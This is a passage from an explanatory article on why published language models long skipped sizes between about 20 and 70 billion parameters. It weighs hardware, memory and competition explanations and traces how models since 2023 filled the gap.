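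The simulations also treat every model's size as independent of the others, but developers clearly copied GPT-3's size. Jurassic-1 has 178 billion parameters, OPT-175B has 175 billion and BLOOM has 176 billion. Copying produces clusters of similar sizes with gaps between them. The test is therefore fair evidence that the sizes of language models did not follow a smooth trend with independent scatter, but it can't identify the cause.

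### Five explanations

Jones suspected that special infrastructure explained the gap. With a budget of around £100 million, plus £10 million a year for electricity, a developer can build a supercomputer more cheaply than it can rent the same capacity, and Jones assumed that such machines had the memory for larger models. Villalobos and colleagues found little support for this explanation. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French supercomputer, and some Chinese teams also used supercomputers, but developers trained most models on both sides of the gap on types of chip that anyone could rent.

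A second possible explanation is the fixed cost of splitting a model across servers, which in 2021 was necessary above about 20 billion parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineering costs $1 million. At 20 tokens per parameter and the rental price of October 2026, the final training run of a 30-billion-parameter model costs about $240,000, so the engineering makes the project about five times as expensive. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the run costs $1.3 million, and the engineering slightly less than doubles the total. A team facing that fixed cost would have a reason to skip sizes just above 20 billion parameters.

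Villalobos and colleagues were confident that this difficulty existed but not that it was great enough to explain the gap. They wrote to people who train large models, and none named the server boundary as a major factor in choosing a size. Nvidia's speed tests also count against this explanation, since going from one server to two did not slow training.

The memory needed to run a model could matter more than the memory needed to train it. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model takes 40 GB to run and fits on one large GPU. A 40-billion-parameter model takes 80 GB, which fills the larger A100 and leaves no room for activations. A 70-billion-parameter model needs two such A100s or six 24 GB gaming cards, according to *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024). EleutherAI told Villalobos and colleagues that it had stopped at 20 billion because of the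 memory needed to run larger models.

Other developers with similar aims, including Meta and BigScience, built models far too large for one GPU. Meta released OPT-175B to give more researchers access to a large model, even though running it took 16 GPUs. Splitting a model across GPUs is easier for running than for training, because running it sends data through the layers in only one direction.

Unequal access to compute would explain why poorer groups stayed below the gap, but not why rich companies published nothing inside it. Google, DeepMind and Microsoft all published models on both sides. A company outside the AI industry could also afford to train a model inside the gap. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model for finance, took about 650,000 GPU-hours and cost $2.67 million.

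The last explanation is competition with GPT-3. Developers who wanted to beat it at generating text expected to need a model at least as large, while those with other goals could use much smaller ones. Of the 14 systems that Villalobos and colleagues list above the gap, ten were notable for setting a record in language generation. Of the 15 below it, only Turing-NLG was notable for that reason, and it came out before GPT-3. However, Villalobos and colleagues assigned these labels quickly from the papers' abstracts, already knowing which side of the gap each model was on.

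If competition caused the gap, earlier jumps in model size should have left gaps too, but they did not. Word2Vec was ten times larger than earlier language models, and no gap followed. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that 2020 was different because scaling laws had given developers a reason to want larger models, and because the jump to GPT-3 greatly raised the cost of training. They consider competition the best-supported explanation and think the fixed overhead of splitting models probably contributed, but they are not confident that the two together explain the whole gap.

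### Models inside the gap since 2023

Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it did. In February 2023, seven months after their paper, Meta released the first version of LLaMA, whose largest model has 65 billion parameters. The table lists some well-known language models that followed. Each is the largest in its release, so it would still be included under the rule of counting only the largest.

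| Released | Model | Developer | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | 65 billion |
| March 2023 | Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | 40 billion |
| March 2023 | BloombergGPT | Bloomberg | 50 billion |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek-LLM | DeepSeek | 67 billion |
| December 2023 | Mixtral | Mistral AI | 47 billion (13 billion active) |
| May 2024 | Chameleon | Meta | 34 billion |
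| November 2024 | Qwen2.5 Coder | Alibaba | 32 billion |
| January 2025 | Mistral Small 3 | Mistral AI | 24 billion |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | Google DeepMind | 31 billion |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26 billion (3.4 billion active) |

By the end of March 2023, the widest gap ran from 20 to 40 billion parameters, a factor of 2 instead of 3.5. With all the models in the table included, it runs from 50 to 65 billion, a factor of 1.3. As the team predicted, other kinds of model now fall between 20 and 70 billion too, including the video generator Step-Video and the image generator FLUX.2.

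The gap closed because developers changed how they chose a model's size, not because they had new hardware. Meta trained LLaMA on A100s, the type of GPU it had used for OPT-175B. *LLaMA* (2023) presents a set of models designed to perform as well as possible for a given running cost, trained on more text than was usual. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. The set also included a 33-billion-parameter model, as *From Words to Watts* (2023) notes.

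People were slower to use models of this size than developers were to release them. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. Open models with 15 to 70 billion parameters had negligible use there until Qwen2.5 Coder 32B arrived in November 2024. The data come from one platform and leave out models that people run on their own machines. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, decided against using OpenRouter's figures because they favour models that are hard to get elsewhere.

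*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) counted the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the papers that used open models, 12,198 used one with 7 billion parameters, 2,109 used one with 32 billion and 4,605 used one with 70 billion. No size between 32 and 70 billion was among the ten most common. A plot of these papers by model size would still have a gap, but the gap would mostly reflect which sizes developers offered. About two thirds of the papers that used open models used one from Meta, whose most popular Llama models had 7, 8, 13 or 70 billion parameters.

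### Forecasts based on the gap

In a summary of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the gap suggests "some underlying constraints" on model size, which might cause sudden breaks in growth later. One example was a limit at about 10 trillion parameters. Nvidia's researchers had shown that 3,072 GPUs could train a dense model with a trillion parameters, and Summit, then the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer, had nine times as many GPUs. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that larger dense models would probably need memory outside the GPUs, bigger supercomputers or links between supercomputers.

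Nobody has tested this prediction in public. *Scaling AI Cost and Performance of AI at the Leading Edge*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG as the largest publicly known dense models. The largest models whose developers have since disclosed their designs are mixtures of experts.

The calculation also overstates the problem of memory. Nvidia's 3,072 GPUs held six copies of the model, each on 512 GPUs, to speed up training. At 16 bytes per parameter, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters needs 160,000 GB, or less than 6 GB on each of Summit's 27,648 GPUs before activations. Each of those GPUs has 16 GB. The real difficulty would have been training time and cost. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 24 times as much as Grok 4, and cost about $26 billion at the October 2026 rental price.

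The cost of running models also discouraged such sizes. Erdil estimated that hardware available in 2024 could serve even a 100-trillion-parameter model, but at about $3,000 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Models had also begun to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which made cheap and fast tokens more valuable. Developers could also use extra compute to generate better training data instead of building a larger network.

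Villalobos and colleagues also predicted that after a sudden jump in size, notable smaller models would stop competing at the same tasks, at least where scaling laws held. LLaMA's smaller versions contradicted this within a year. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that its model matched or beat models with hundreds of billions of parameters on some tasks, though its developers had built it for finance and ran the tests themselves. Small models also lowered the price of a given level of performance. Scientific American reported that the price of using a model that scores just over 60 per cent on MMLU fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents.

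The team was more accurate in a related prediction, that a sudden jump by one well-funded developer could push its rivals to spend more. Spending has risen enormously since GPT-3, although ChatGPT's commercial success is at least as likely a cause.

### Distinguishing a technical threshold from an incentive

A gap in a plot of model sizes can mean that developers could not train models in that range or that they had no reason to publish them. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

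| Evidence | If training is hard in that range | If incentives leave the range empty |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller versions of larger models | Few or none in the range | Common in the range |
| Training records | Failures or lost speed that begin in the range | Nothing unusual in the range |
| What closes the gap | Better hardware, software or training methods | A new goal, or a cheaper way to compete |
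| Developers who already train larger models | They avoid the range too | They fill it when they have a use for it |

The most useful evidence is the smaller versions of PaLM and HyperCLOVA that the dataset left out, along with a 68-billion-parameter version of FLAN, all of which fall inside the gap. With these and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that did not meet the notability criteria, the widest empty stretch shrinks to a factor of two. Several developers could therefore train models of these sizes while the gap existed, but did not choose them as their main models.

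Training records also mostly suggest that instability did not cause the gap. Meta's test models first became unstable at 65 billion parameters, but the loss spikes were worse in the largest model, which was well above the gap. Developers were publishing many models of that larger size. If instability had stopped them from publishing models between 20 and 70 billion parameters, it should have stopped them from publishing larger ones too.

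The one-time work of setting up to split a model is harder to rule out as the cause of the gap, because it would also have shrunk as software for splitting models spread. It could have discouraged newcomers without affecting Google or Nvidia, which had already done it. The order in which newcomers and established developers filled the gap does not settle the question, because Meta, which had already trained OPT-175B, was first with LLaMA, but Bloomberg and the Technology Innovation Institute followed a month later.

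To avoid choosing a gap to fit data already seen, a forecaster can write down its edges and count only models released later. One candidate comes from the table of models since 2023, where every model from 2024 onwards has 34 billion parameters or fewer. Each of these takes at most 68 GB in a 16-bit format and fits on one 80 GB GPU. The table includes only a selection of models, so this may be an accident. If the memory needed to run a model is the cause, the limit should rise to about 140 billion parameters as GPUs with 288 GB become common, and developers should release more dense models between 35 and 140 billion. If developers are mainly copying one another's sizes, new models should keep clustering around 30 and 70 billion regardless of which GPUs people own.
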